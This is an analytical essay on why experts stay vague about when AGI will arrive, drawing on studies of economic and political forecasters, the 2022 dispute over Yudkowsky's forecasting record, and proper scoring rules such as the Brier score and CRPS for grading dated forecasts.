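These contests don't explain vagueness, since a forecaster can't win one with an answer like "soon". But Laster and colleagues also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists kept phone numbers. Some forecasters may build a reputation as permanent optimists or pessimists so that journalists who want an extreme view will call them, whether or not that view proves correct. A permanent optimist about AI could keep getting these calls while staying vague about dates.

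### Remembered misses and claimed hits

Most public statements about AI aren't entries in a contest, and the expert can choose how exact to be. The scores below are invented, but they show why someone who expects to be right might still avoid naming a date:

| Statement | AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | AGI does not arrive by then |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI will arrive by the end of 2030" | +10, a clear success | −10, a failure that critics can quote |
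| "AGI could come soon" | +6, the expert can claim to have foreseen it | 0, "soon" has not run out |

An expert who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 can expect 2 points from the dated statement and 3.6 from the vague one. She would need to be more than 71% sure before the dated statement had the higher expected score. Adding "60%" to the dated statement should reduce the penalty for a miss, but only if people remember the 60% as well as the date.

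Whether an expert gains from being vague depends on how harshly people treat a miss, and in economic forecasting they can be forgiving. According to Laster and colleagues, *Business Week* ran a photograph and write-up of the economist whose forecast had come closest, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner for its winner. Reporters had good reason not to draw attention to the worst forecasters, who might have stopped taking part. If a miss loses 2 points rather than 10, anyone who is more than 33% sure does better by naming the date.

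AI forecasters who give interviews have no such arrangement with a newsletter, and critics can collect their failed dates. Journalists who want another interview with a chief executive may still go easy on them about missed dates. Vagueness therefore may not always help a forecaster, and someone with little reputation to lose may gain a lot from a bold date.

### Money, recruitment and silence

AI companies also have commercial reasons to care what people believe about timelines. A company raising money for data centers gains if investors think powerful AI will come soon enough to pay for them. It can recruit more easily if engineers think the most important work will happen in the next few years. It may want regulators to expect distant dates, so that new rules seem less urgent, or near ones, so that it can argue that rules would let a rival country get ahead. A listener therefore can't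 tell which way to adjust a predicted date just from knowing that the speaker works for an AI company.

Vagueness helps a company that addresses all these people at once. Investors can take "soon" to mean three years, while officials take it to mean fifteen. Securities law also gives companies reason to be careful about what they promise investors.

These motives are hard to prove in any particular case, but similar ones seem to affect financial forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues review evidence that stock analysts are too optimistic about companies because their employers want banking business and trading commissions, and because the analysts want access to the companies' managers. One study they cite, by Hong and Kubik, found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after accounting for accuracy.

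Employers' interests slant only some forecasts. Laster and colleagues found that a forecaster's industry explained less than 1% of the variation in whether growth forecasts were above or below the consensus. They contrast this with Ito's earlier finding that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward what would benefit the forecaster's employer. Importers and exporters have obvious and opposite interests in an exchange rate, while nearly every firm benefits from growth. AI timelines look more like exchange rates, because an AI company has far more at stake in them than most employers do.

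An expert may also stay silent because an employer restricts what they can say. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", his predictions for AI over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that OpenAI hired him a year later, that he was then "limited in his ability to speculate publicly", and that a promised sequel about 2027 and beyond never appeared. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The blog's author helped with the sequel, so this is a sympathetic account, and it gives no details of the restriction.

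Kokotajlo's career shows incentives both for and against making specific predictions. His detailed forecast got some things wrong, such as placing American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 when they came in late 2022, but a leading AI company still hired him. Once there, he presumably knew more, but the public heard less from him. Someone who saw only his silence might have concluded that he was avoiding commitment or had changed his mind.

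### Do economic forecasters behave like this?

Economic forecasters publish numbers regularly and soon learn the outcome, so researchers can check whether incentives distort their forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues analyzed 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth from *Business Week*'s annual survey, covering 1972 to 2004. They couldn't observe the forecasters' private evidence, so they inferred how much weight forecasters gave it from how much growth varied, how much the forecasts varied and how closely the two moved together. Forecasters gave their own evidence a weight of about 27%, twice the 13% that would have made their forecasts most accurate.

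Competition for attention should produce this kind of exaggeration, which is the opposite of moving forecasts toward the consensus. But Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident forecasters would also give their own evidence too much weight. Their estimate also assumes that all forecasters start from the same view of the economy, and they say it could overstate the exaggeration if forecasters don't.

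Laster and colleagues have better evidence of a motive because they compared forecasters by type of employer. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent forecasters to care most about publicity. In 1,197 growth forecasts published in the Blue Chip newsletter from 1976 to 1995, independent forecasters differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, and forecasters at industrial companies by 0.37. Forecasters who wanted accuracy could have moved toward the consensus, whose typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. But the independent forecasters also made the largest errors, so some of the gap could reflect less skill or more overconfidence.

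Success seems to make forecasters bolder. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (2019) compares stock analysts who only just made an annual "all-star" list with those who only just missed it, who should otherwise be similar. The new stars became bolder, more optimistic and less accurate, while investors reacted more strongly to their forecast revisions. If AI experts are similar, fame will not make them more careful.

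### What happens when forecasters are anonymous

If forecasters distort their views to protect or build a reputation, hiding their names should make them more honest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't publish names. When Stark repeated Lamont's test on this survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), the results contradicted Lamont's. The two surveys also differed in method, which Stark thought could help to explain both results, so the contradiction is not clear evidence that anonymity works.

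Other evidence from the Philadelphia survey suggests that anonymity does little to reduce exaggeration. When Marinovic and colleagues compared the survey with one that named its forecasters, the anonymous forecasts were more spread out, which could mean more exaggeration. *Biased surveys*, a set of slides on the same survey, estimates that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30% to 100% less dispersed than the forecasts they submit, a very wide range that depends on a model of their incentives. Anonymity may do little because many economists send the survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, as people in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues.

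A change at the information company Thomson Reuters provided a better test, because it made some analysts' research anonymous while others stayed named. Lin, in *Anonymous Forecasts*, found that the anonymous analysts then issued less optimistic and more accurate earnings forecasts than the named ones. The effect was stronger for analysts whom readers couldn't easily identify from other sources, as one would expect if anonymity caused it. Lin attributes the effect to less pressure from employers to please clients.

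Making forecasts easier to check may also help. In *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng studied a randomly assigned change that gave investors faster and cheaper access to companies' official filings. In response, analysts' forecasts became less bold, less optimistic and more accurate. Because the change was randomly assigned, the analysts' own characteristics are unlikely to explain the result.

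Laboratory evidence partly supports the reputation model. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, participants reported information to evaluators, who compared the reports with the truth to judge how well informed the participants were. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, but they also behaved in two ways that the standard theory didn't predict.

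A forecast can be slanted without being strategic. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes a study in which Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert matched forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did. Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. They may have been cheering for their side, or they may have sincerely believed that its policies would work. An AI executive who predicts AGI within three years could also be sincere, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to start or join an AI company.

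### Has anyone tested AI experts?

No comparable test of AI experts seems to have been published. It would need to compare the AI timelines researchers give under their own names with those they give anonymously, preferably with researchers randomly assigned to the two groups. AI Impacts estimates that voluntary public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. But this estimate is rough, and incentives may not be the cause of the difference. People who expect AI soon may be more likely to speak up, even if everyone who speaks is honest.

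The economic studies also don't test for vagueness, the behavior that matters most for AI timelines. Their forecasters had to supply a number, so the studies can show exaggeration or shading but not whether the same people would have been vague if allowed. To test this directly, researchers could ask 400 AI experts to privately give a probability distribution for when a clearly defined system will arrive, and then to write two sentences about timelines for publication. Half would know that their names would appear and half that they wouldn't. If the named experts left out dates and probabilities much more often than the anonymous ones, despite having given similar numbers in private, that would be good evidence of strategic vagueness.

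## What does vagueness cost, and when is it justified?

Political commentators, like AI executives, rarely have to show how often they have been right. Tetlock spent about twenty years testing the commentators' predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that his study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Experts typically gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives a larger figure, 82,361, because it counts each probability separately.

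The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, add that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, draws a milder conclusion because undergraduates who answered the questions did worse than the experts.

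Tetlock found that some experts had modest foresight. They drew on many sources, doubted themselves and often said "maybe", while the worst forecasters applied one big idea everywhere and were far more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible". Listeners who dismiss anyone who hedges will therefore tend to dismiss the better experts. But Tetlock could discover this only because he made those who hedged give numerical probabilities.

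He also had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part. The study could therefore show how well experts predict in general, but it couldn't damage any individual expert's reputation.

### "Right but early" and "almost happened"

Many experts whose predictions failed did not accept that they were wrong. Tetlock and colleagues describe two classic defenses, that the event will still happen later and that it almost happened. Tetlock gives further examples in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his 2005 book on the study. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When none turned up, some asked for patience and others said the weapons had gone to Syria. A third group admitted overestimating the arsenal but called this the right mistake, since underestimating it would have been more dangerous.

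Any of these defenses can be reasonable. If AGI arrives in 2031, someone who predicted it by 2030 deserves more credit than someone who predicted 2060. But vague wording lets any forecaster use these defenses, whether or not they deserve to.

Suppose an expert says there is an 80% chance that an AI will score at least 90 on a particular set of legal tests by the end of 2028, and the best score by then is 70. She can say that an AI will pass in 2029, and she may be right, but everyone can see that she missed her deadline. If she had said only that AI lawyers were coming "soon", she wouldn't have to defend herself, because 2029 would still count as soon.

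A target score of 90 also makes it easy to judge a claim that the prediction almost came true, since 70 isn't very close. If she had predicted "human-level legal AI", she could point to any impressive product as a near miss. Because she said 80% rather than "might", she can't easily claim afterward that she was only urging caution. A forecaster who thinks a 10% risk justifies precautions can give the 10% and recommend the precautions separately.

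### The argument over Yudkowsky's track record

In May 2022, the user Jotto999 published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post begins with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says nobody can predict when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that forecasters earn prestige only if they register their predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

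The post's real target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. That spring, Metaculus forecasters had twice moved their predicted date for "weakly general" AI several years earlier, the second time after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could chat and play video games. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter about watching others slowly move in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had "jumped ahead of 6 years earlier".

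The jibe rests on the sound idea that good forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability from 30% to 40% next month should raise it today. But Yudkowsky had not published his own probabilities, so nobody could compare his forecasts with those he was mocking.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that in his first tweet, in April, he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. The question implied that the date would move closer again, which it did within a month, and he claimed it as "a successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre, another commenter, objected that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten the tweet anyway.

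The commenter artifex pointed out that the prediction was also too easy. Metaculus dates move so much that artifex gave an 80% chance that the site's "general AI" forecast would move another five years earlier at some point in the next three years. That forecast went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later back to March 2038, so someone who had implied a move in either direction could have claimed success.

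Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the longer trend. One forecaster recalled that the community's predicted date for weakly general AI had been 2042 before it began to move earlier, and by 2026 it was September 2027. If Yudkowsky had written in April 2022 that he was 90% sure the community would predict an earlier date in three years' time, he would deserve clear credit.

Yudkowsky's most persuasive defender was Kokotajlo, who said Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record. Jotto999 accepted this and changed "claimed" in the post to "implied". Kokotajlo believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but said he had little record to prove it and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. This seems the right attitude for an expert without a scored record, since he may well know better but strangers have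 no way to tell.

Other commenters tried to piece together Yudkowsky's record from whatever they could find. One noted that he had bought stocks on March 23, 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Another found two public bets he had lost and none he had won. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later forum post, drew on old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and judged his record worse than its author had expected. The author acknowledged that his search method affected how representative his examples were. Admirers could search the same archives for successes, and neither side would know how many predictions it had missed.

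Commenters also disagreed about who had won Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had said AI would learn to use Cyc, a database of facts written for computers, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Zack Davis thought large language models had clearly refuted this. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had done better on timelines. But he thought Yudkowsky's idea of a tiny team's AI suddenly taking over the world looked even less plausible than in 2008, because AI projects had become so large.

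A commenter called habryka replied that OpenAI had built its leading models with only a few dozen people. Ten months later, Davis checked this claim against the list of contributors to GPT-4. He counted about 290 names, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

### What listeners lose

A single result can be luck, so the standard way to judge a forecaster, as Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is to score many predictions together. If 100 commentators answered three yes-or-no questions about AI by flipping coins, about 12 of them would get all three right and could appear to be skilled forecasters. With 20 questions, almost certainly none of them would get every answer right.

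Vague predictions can't be scored in this way, so listeners have to judge experts by their fame, credentials or confidence. In politics, these are poor guides. Gardner and Tetlock say that people with doctorates, professorships or Nobel Prizes forecast hardly better than attentive newspaper readers. In his book, Tetlock also reports that experts with the qualities the media want in pundits, such as tenacity in an argument, tend to have worse judgment. A listener who picks the most forceful AI expert on a panel may therefore do worse than one who picks at random.

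A vague forecast also leaves out information that the expert already has. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. But they wrote in their report to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable, and he approved the invasion, which failed. Kennedy might have approved it even if he had seen the number, but he would have known what his advisers believed.

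Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a retraining program that will save $5 billion if AI replaces most call-center workers by 2030, and nothing if it doesn't. The program is worth the money if the chance is above 20%. An adviser who calls the change "unlikely" could mean 10% or 40%, so the government can't tell whether to fund the program.

People who rely on forecasts don't always mind when the forecasts are inaccurate. During the Second World War, the statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. According to Gardner and Tetlock, he was told that the commanding general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes". Experts have little reason to build a track record if the people who use their forecasts don't ask for one.

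### Reasons for not naming a date

A commenter called adamShimi defended Yudkowsky by arguing that there isn't enough evidence to say when AGI will arrive, and that a precise prediction would imply that there is. Jotto999 replied that a forecaster who is very uncertain should "just give a wider distribution". Kokotajlo, for example, has given a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

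adamShimi answered that some beliefs are too hard to turn into a distribution, even though they still support rough conclusions. This is a fair point about the exact shape of a curve. But such a person can usually still say whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 5% and below 60%, and those two limits already tell a listener more than "nobody knows". Decisions also require a rough probability whether or not anyone writes it down. As Friedman and colleagues point out, nobody can sensibly support a risky policy without believing that it is likely enough to succeed to justify the cost.

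**"There is no agreed event."** Experts can reasonably refuse to give a date for "AGI" when listeners will each understand the term differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, find that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines. But they also find that people in the same organization who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so better definitions wouldn't remove all of the disagreement.

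An expert can avoid the problem by defining a specific event. The harder objection is that a well-defined event may be the wrong one. "AI can do 99% of remote jobs" is fairly clear, but its date could depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people, and those laws have little to do with when AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Someone who cares about the danger has a good reason to keep the vaguer concept of dangerously powerful AI as well. They can still give dates for two or three clear events that they expect shortly before it.

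One argument for vagueness is that a number will mislead people or speed up a race. Audiences often remember a single year and forget the uncertainty around it. An expert can reduce this problem by always giving several years with probabilities, such as "one chance in four by 2029, even odds by 2032 and one in four that it takes until after 2045", which takes about ten seconds to say.

The fear of a race is more serious. A company that hears that AGI is two years away may cut safety testing to get there first, and a government may do the same to beat a rival country. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limitations of AGI forecasting and call it "reflexivity", meaning that forecasts can change what they predict. Nobody seems to have measured how much published dates speed up AI development.

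Vague claims can also encourage a race, since "AGI is very close" sounds at least as urgent as a median of 2032. Worry about a race is therefore a better reason to say nothing in public than to say "soon". An expert with this worry can give a dated forecast to a trusted third party to publish in five years, which delays the scoring but preserves the record.

Some people who work on AI risk argue that timelines get far too much attention because good plans don't depend on the date. They say that plans are too fragile if each new forecast changes them, and that people should choose work that will be useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as campaigning for a pause in its development. Others argue for planning around a wide range of dates instead of joining a "short timelines" or "long timelines" camp. Sarma and colleagues similarly would replace the question "When will AGI arrive?" with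 the question of how to prepare for several possible futures. They would also have governments agree in advance on signs that should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own.

These are good arguments against fixing on a single year, and a shift in someone's median from 2031 to 2032 should rarely change a career. They are much weaker arguments against giving probabilities. For example, a student might be starting a five-year doctorate that will be useless if advanced AI arrives before she finishes. She needs a rough idea of the odds, but not the date. If she puts the chance at 20%, the doctorate keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have and is probably still worth doing. At 70%, it keeps only 30%, and a shorter project may be better. A campaigner whose plan really is the same for every date needs the odds much less, and can honestly decline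 to discuss timelines.

### Is precision false comfort?

Many foreign policy analysts argue that world politics is too complicated for exact probabilities, and that a figure such as 64% only makes a guess look rigorous. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They predicted, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

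The researchers imitated vaguer ways of speaking by rounding each forecast to the middle of a category. They first used two categories, above and below 50%, because intelligence reports often say only "we judge that", which implies that something is more likely than not. They then used three, to match low, medium and high confidence, and seven equal ones, to match a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain". For example, a forecast of 95% became 75% with two categories, 83% with three and 93% with seven.

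They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 95% scores 0.0025, and rounding it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 25 times as high. If the event doesn't happen, the rounded forecast does better. Rounding therefore helps overconfident forecasters and hurts those whose exact numbers contain real information.

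On the typical question, rounding increased the error as follows:

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained, working in teams | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

These figures are medians. Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, had a mean loss of 562% with two categories, but that exaggerates the damage because their original errors were often so small that a slight increase looks enormous as a percentage. Even so, vague wording reduces accuracy most for the best forecasters. Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that using coarse scales throws away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

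Education, numeracy and style of thinking predicted almost nothing about who benefited from using fine-grained probabilities once the researchers had accounted for forecasting skill. About an hour of training in probability did make a difference.

The critics were partly right, though, because rounding the most extreme probabilities to about 7% or 93% slightly improved the typical score among all forecasters. This suggests that many people who said 1% or 99% were too sure of themselves. Rounding to the official scale of probability words that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, which has narrower categories near 0% and 100%, reduced forecasters' accuracy by less than 1% on the typical question, and superforecasters' by 1.7%. Words can therefore work nearly as well as numbers if everyone agrees on what range each one covers. AI experts who say "soon" or "a real possibility" have no such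 agreement with their listeners, so their vagueness probably loses more accuracy than the rounding in the study did.

### Does this apply to AI timelines?

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar benefits from precision at the shorter and longer horizons in their data. But they say the study can't show what happens over several years, and AGI forecasts often concern events ten or twenty years away.

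There are good reasons to expect less benefit over such long periods. Gardner and Tetlock attribute weather forecasters' good calibration (events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) partly to clear, prompt feedback. Even weather forecasters can't predict much beyond a week. AGI forecasters get almost no feedback, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament's questions also had definite answers, while AGI has no agreed definition.

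An AI researcher with no forecasting training may be most like the volunteers in the top row of the table. Those volunteers lost almost nothing when their forecasts were grouped into seven categories, but about 10% when there were only two. If AI researchers are similar, it would be silly to argue over whether the chance of AGI by 2032 is 41% or 43%, but reasonable to ask whether it is nearer 10%, 40% or 70%. Most public statements about timelines don't give that much detail.

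Researchers could test this by rounding forecasts about narrower AI milestones whose outcomes are already known, and comparing questions that closed after three months with those that closed after three years. If precision helped steadily less as the horizon lengthened, that would be a good reason to use broader categories for AGI, but not to avoid probabilities, because a listener still needs to know which broad category the expert means.

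### Signs of honest and strategic vagueness

The most useful sign of whether an expert is vague because they are uncertain is how they respond when asked for a wide distribution. Honestly uncertain people lose little by saying "10% by 2028, 50% by 2040 and 25% after 2070", since hardly any outcome would make them look foolish. If they refuse even with plenty of time and a definition of their own choosing, uncertainty seems less likely to be the reason for their vagueness. It still could be, because some uncertain people dislike giving numbers or don't trust journalists to report them properly.

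Another sign is whether the vagueness depends on the audience. An executive who doesn't know when AGI will arrive should be about equally vague with investors and regulators. If he gives investors a date and tells a parliamentary committee a month later that nobody can predict it, he is probably being vague when it suits him. His stated reason for being vague should also match what he does. Someone who withholds a date for fear of starting a race shouldn't tell conferences that AGI is almost here.

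Honest forecasters should also be willing to say in advance what would show they were wrong. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that both sides of a policy debate should name the evidence that would settle it and the conditions under which they would admit a mistake. An expert who won't give a date for AGI could still say, "If AI can't run a small company unaided by 2032, I have misunderstood something important."

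After the event, listeners can check whether experts treat successes and failures alike. Someone who says "it almost happened" after a miss should be just as ready to say "it almost didn't" after a hit. Experts should also accept blame as readily as they take credit, and this is where Yudkowsky's conduct in 2022 looks weakest. He seems to have sincerely believed that the evidence was too thin to give a date, since he had said so repeatedly, and he did put a probability on a bet with Christiano about an AI mathematics result. But he took credit for a prediction he had only implied, and he probably would not have counted it as a miss if the Metaculus forecast had moved the other way.

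## How can a forecast of a date be scored?

Arguments like the one over Yudkowsky's record would be much shorter if both sides had agreed beforehand on a formula for grading forecasts. The formula should reward accuracy and give forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. Statisticians call a formula that meets the second condition a proper scoring rule.

Some natural formulas fail this test. The simplest is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a course for weather forecasters, gives the example of an event with a 40% chance. Saying 40% gives an expected gap of 0.48, but saying 0% reduces it to 0.40. Under this formula, a forecaster who thought AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 would get the best expected score by saying 0%.

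### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the gap. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. Her score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the score she expects is:

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change p(1 − p), because it doesn't depend on her report. The other part, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she expects the lowest score if she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 40%, her expected score is 0.24 if she reports 40%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.40 if she reports 0%.

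The proof also shows that reporting 50% when she believes 40% raises her expected Brier score by only 0.01. A penalty that small does little to deter an executive who wants a better headline, unless a lot depends on her score.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes extreme forecasts much more than the Brier score does when they turn out wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores only 0.009 higher. If it doesn't, the 99.9% forecast scores 2.3 lower, at −6.9 against −4.6. The Brier scores for the same two misses are almost equal, at 0.980 for the 99% forecast and 0.998 for the 99.9% forecast. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to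 forecast rare events with serious consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal.

Proper rules all favor the true probability, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70% and forecasts of 90% and 51%. The Brier score favors 51%, while another proper rule, the spherical score, favors 90%. Organizers should therefore choose the rule before they see any forecasts. They should also state the scale, since some researchers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, double the Brier score so that it runs from 0 to 2.

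### From one deadline to several

To score a forecast of a date, organizers can ask for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, give each year a Brier score, and add up the scores. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, do this for an AI system that passes a clearly defined test, and the first system passes in 2029:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | Total |
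|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | No | No | Yes | Yes | |
| A's forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | |
| A's score | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | **0.44** |
| B's forecast | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |
| B's score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **1.00** |

B may have answered 50% for every year to express uncertainty, but those answers imply an even chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 and no chance that it happens in the next three years. Asking about several dates exposes this kind of mistake, which a single question about 2030 would not reveal.

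A forecaster minimizes each of the four expected scores by reporting honest probabilities. This also minimizes the expected total, so the total score is proper. The outcomes are linked, since an event that has happened by 2029 has also happened by 2030, but the expected total is still the sum of the four expected scores.

Because the yearly outcomes are linked, four yearly scores are much weaker evidence than scores on four unrelated questions. One surprising breakthrough in 2027 would have given A a total of 1.64, and B would have won.

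### Grading a forecast before the event happens

People can start grading the forecasts before the event happens. By the end of 2028, A has scored 0.10 and B has scored 0.50, although no system has passed the test yet. A's final total will be 0.44 if a system passes by the end of 2030 and 0.84 if none does. B's will be 1.00 either way, so A is already certain to finish with the lower, and therefore better, score.

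Scoring a forecast year by year is very useful for AGI, which may be decades away. If graders waited for AGI to arrive, people who predicted it for 2027 wouldn't get a bad score until it did. With yearly scoring, their scores start to get worse at the end of 2027 if AGI hasn't arrived. Graders should leave years that haven't ended yet unscored rather than count them as successes or failures.

However, interim scores favour people who expect late dates. Suppose a third forecaster, C, says 0% for all four years. At the end of 2028, C has a perfect score of 0.00 and is ahead of A. When a system passes in 2029, C's total rises to 2.00, the worst of the three. Until the event happens, the most extreme sceptic always leads, whether or not the scepticism was reasonable. Graders can reduce this problem by publishing the range of possible final totals next to each interim score. At the end of 2028,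 the ranges would be 0.44 to 0.84 for A and 0.00 to 2.00 for C.

Levermore (2023) graded forecasts from a 2016 survey, in which AI experts predicted when AI would reach various narrow milestones, partway through the period they covered. By Levermore's count, the experts expected nine milestones to have been met by early 2023, and ten had been. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore calculated that the score would have been worse if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29). This suggests that the experts' timing was about right for these milestones. But Levermore counted only milestones that someone had publicly met, so the count could miss unpublished work by AI companies.

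Yearly grading still requires a judge who can tell whether the predicted event has happened yet. If people can't agree on that, organizers may have to use intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what a group of people will say rather than by an outside fact.

Forecasters also change their minds, and a fair system has to score their old forecasts as well as their new ones. Otherwise, a forecaster who had doubted an event for two years could switch to 99% the day before an obvious result and be scored only on the 99%. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the usual solution in forecasting tournaments, which is to score the forecast that stands on each day and average the scores.

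### Scoring in years, and what to do about "never"

Organizers could use months or days instead of years. As the intervals shrink, the sum of Brier scores becomes an area, called the continuous ranked probability score:

> CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by time t, and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterward. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this score has the same unit as the thing being forecast, which for a date could be years. If a forecaster names a single date with complete confidence, the score is how far off that date was.

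Graders can therefore compare a chief executive who says only "2028" with a forecaster who gives a full probability distribution over arrival dates. In the yearly version, "2028" counts as a 0% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 100% chance by the end of 2028 and every later year. If the event comes in 2029, the executive scores 1.00, or one year of error, which is the same as B's score and more than twice A's.

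The score also penalizes near misses less than distant ones. If AGI arrives in 2031, a forecaster who was certain of 2030 scores 1, and one who was certain of 2060 scores 29. A logarithmic score based only on the probability given to the exact year would penalize both infinitely, because each gave 2031 no chance. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores of this kind give no credit for putting high probabilities on values close to the right one.

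A forecaster who gives some probability to AGI never arriving can get an infinite score. Suppose she gives it a 20% chance, and AGI arrives in 2040. Every later year adds at least 0.04 to her score for as long as the scoring continues. A simple solution is to stop scoring at a fixed year, such as 2060. "After 2060" and "never" then count as the same answer, which is reasonable because nobody in 2060 will be able to tell them apart.

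Gneiting and Raftery offer a more flexible solution: weighting some dates more than others. The rule stays proper as long as the organizer sets the weights in advance, and the total stays finite if the weights have a finite sum. If each year counted 5% less than the one before, a 20% chance of "never" could add no more than 0.8 to the score after AGI arrived. Organizers could also give extra weight to the years that matter most for a decision, such as the lifetime of a power plant built for data centers.

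### Calibration is easy to fake

Calibration is easy to explain, but it is not enough to grade forecasters on, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated just by knowing the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI milestones happen by their deadlines. Someone who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which milestones will happen. A better-informed forecaster might give 60% to 20 milestones, 12 of which happen, and 10% to the other 80, 8 of which happen. She is equally well calibrated, but her average Brier score is better (lower), at 0.12 rather than 0.16.

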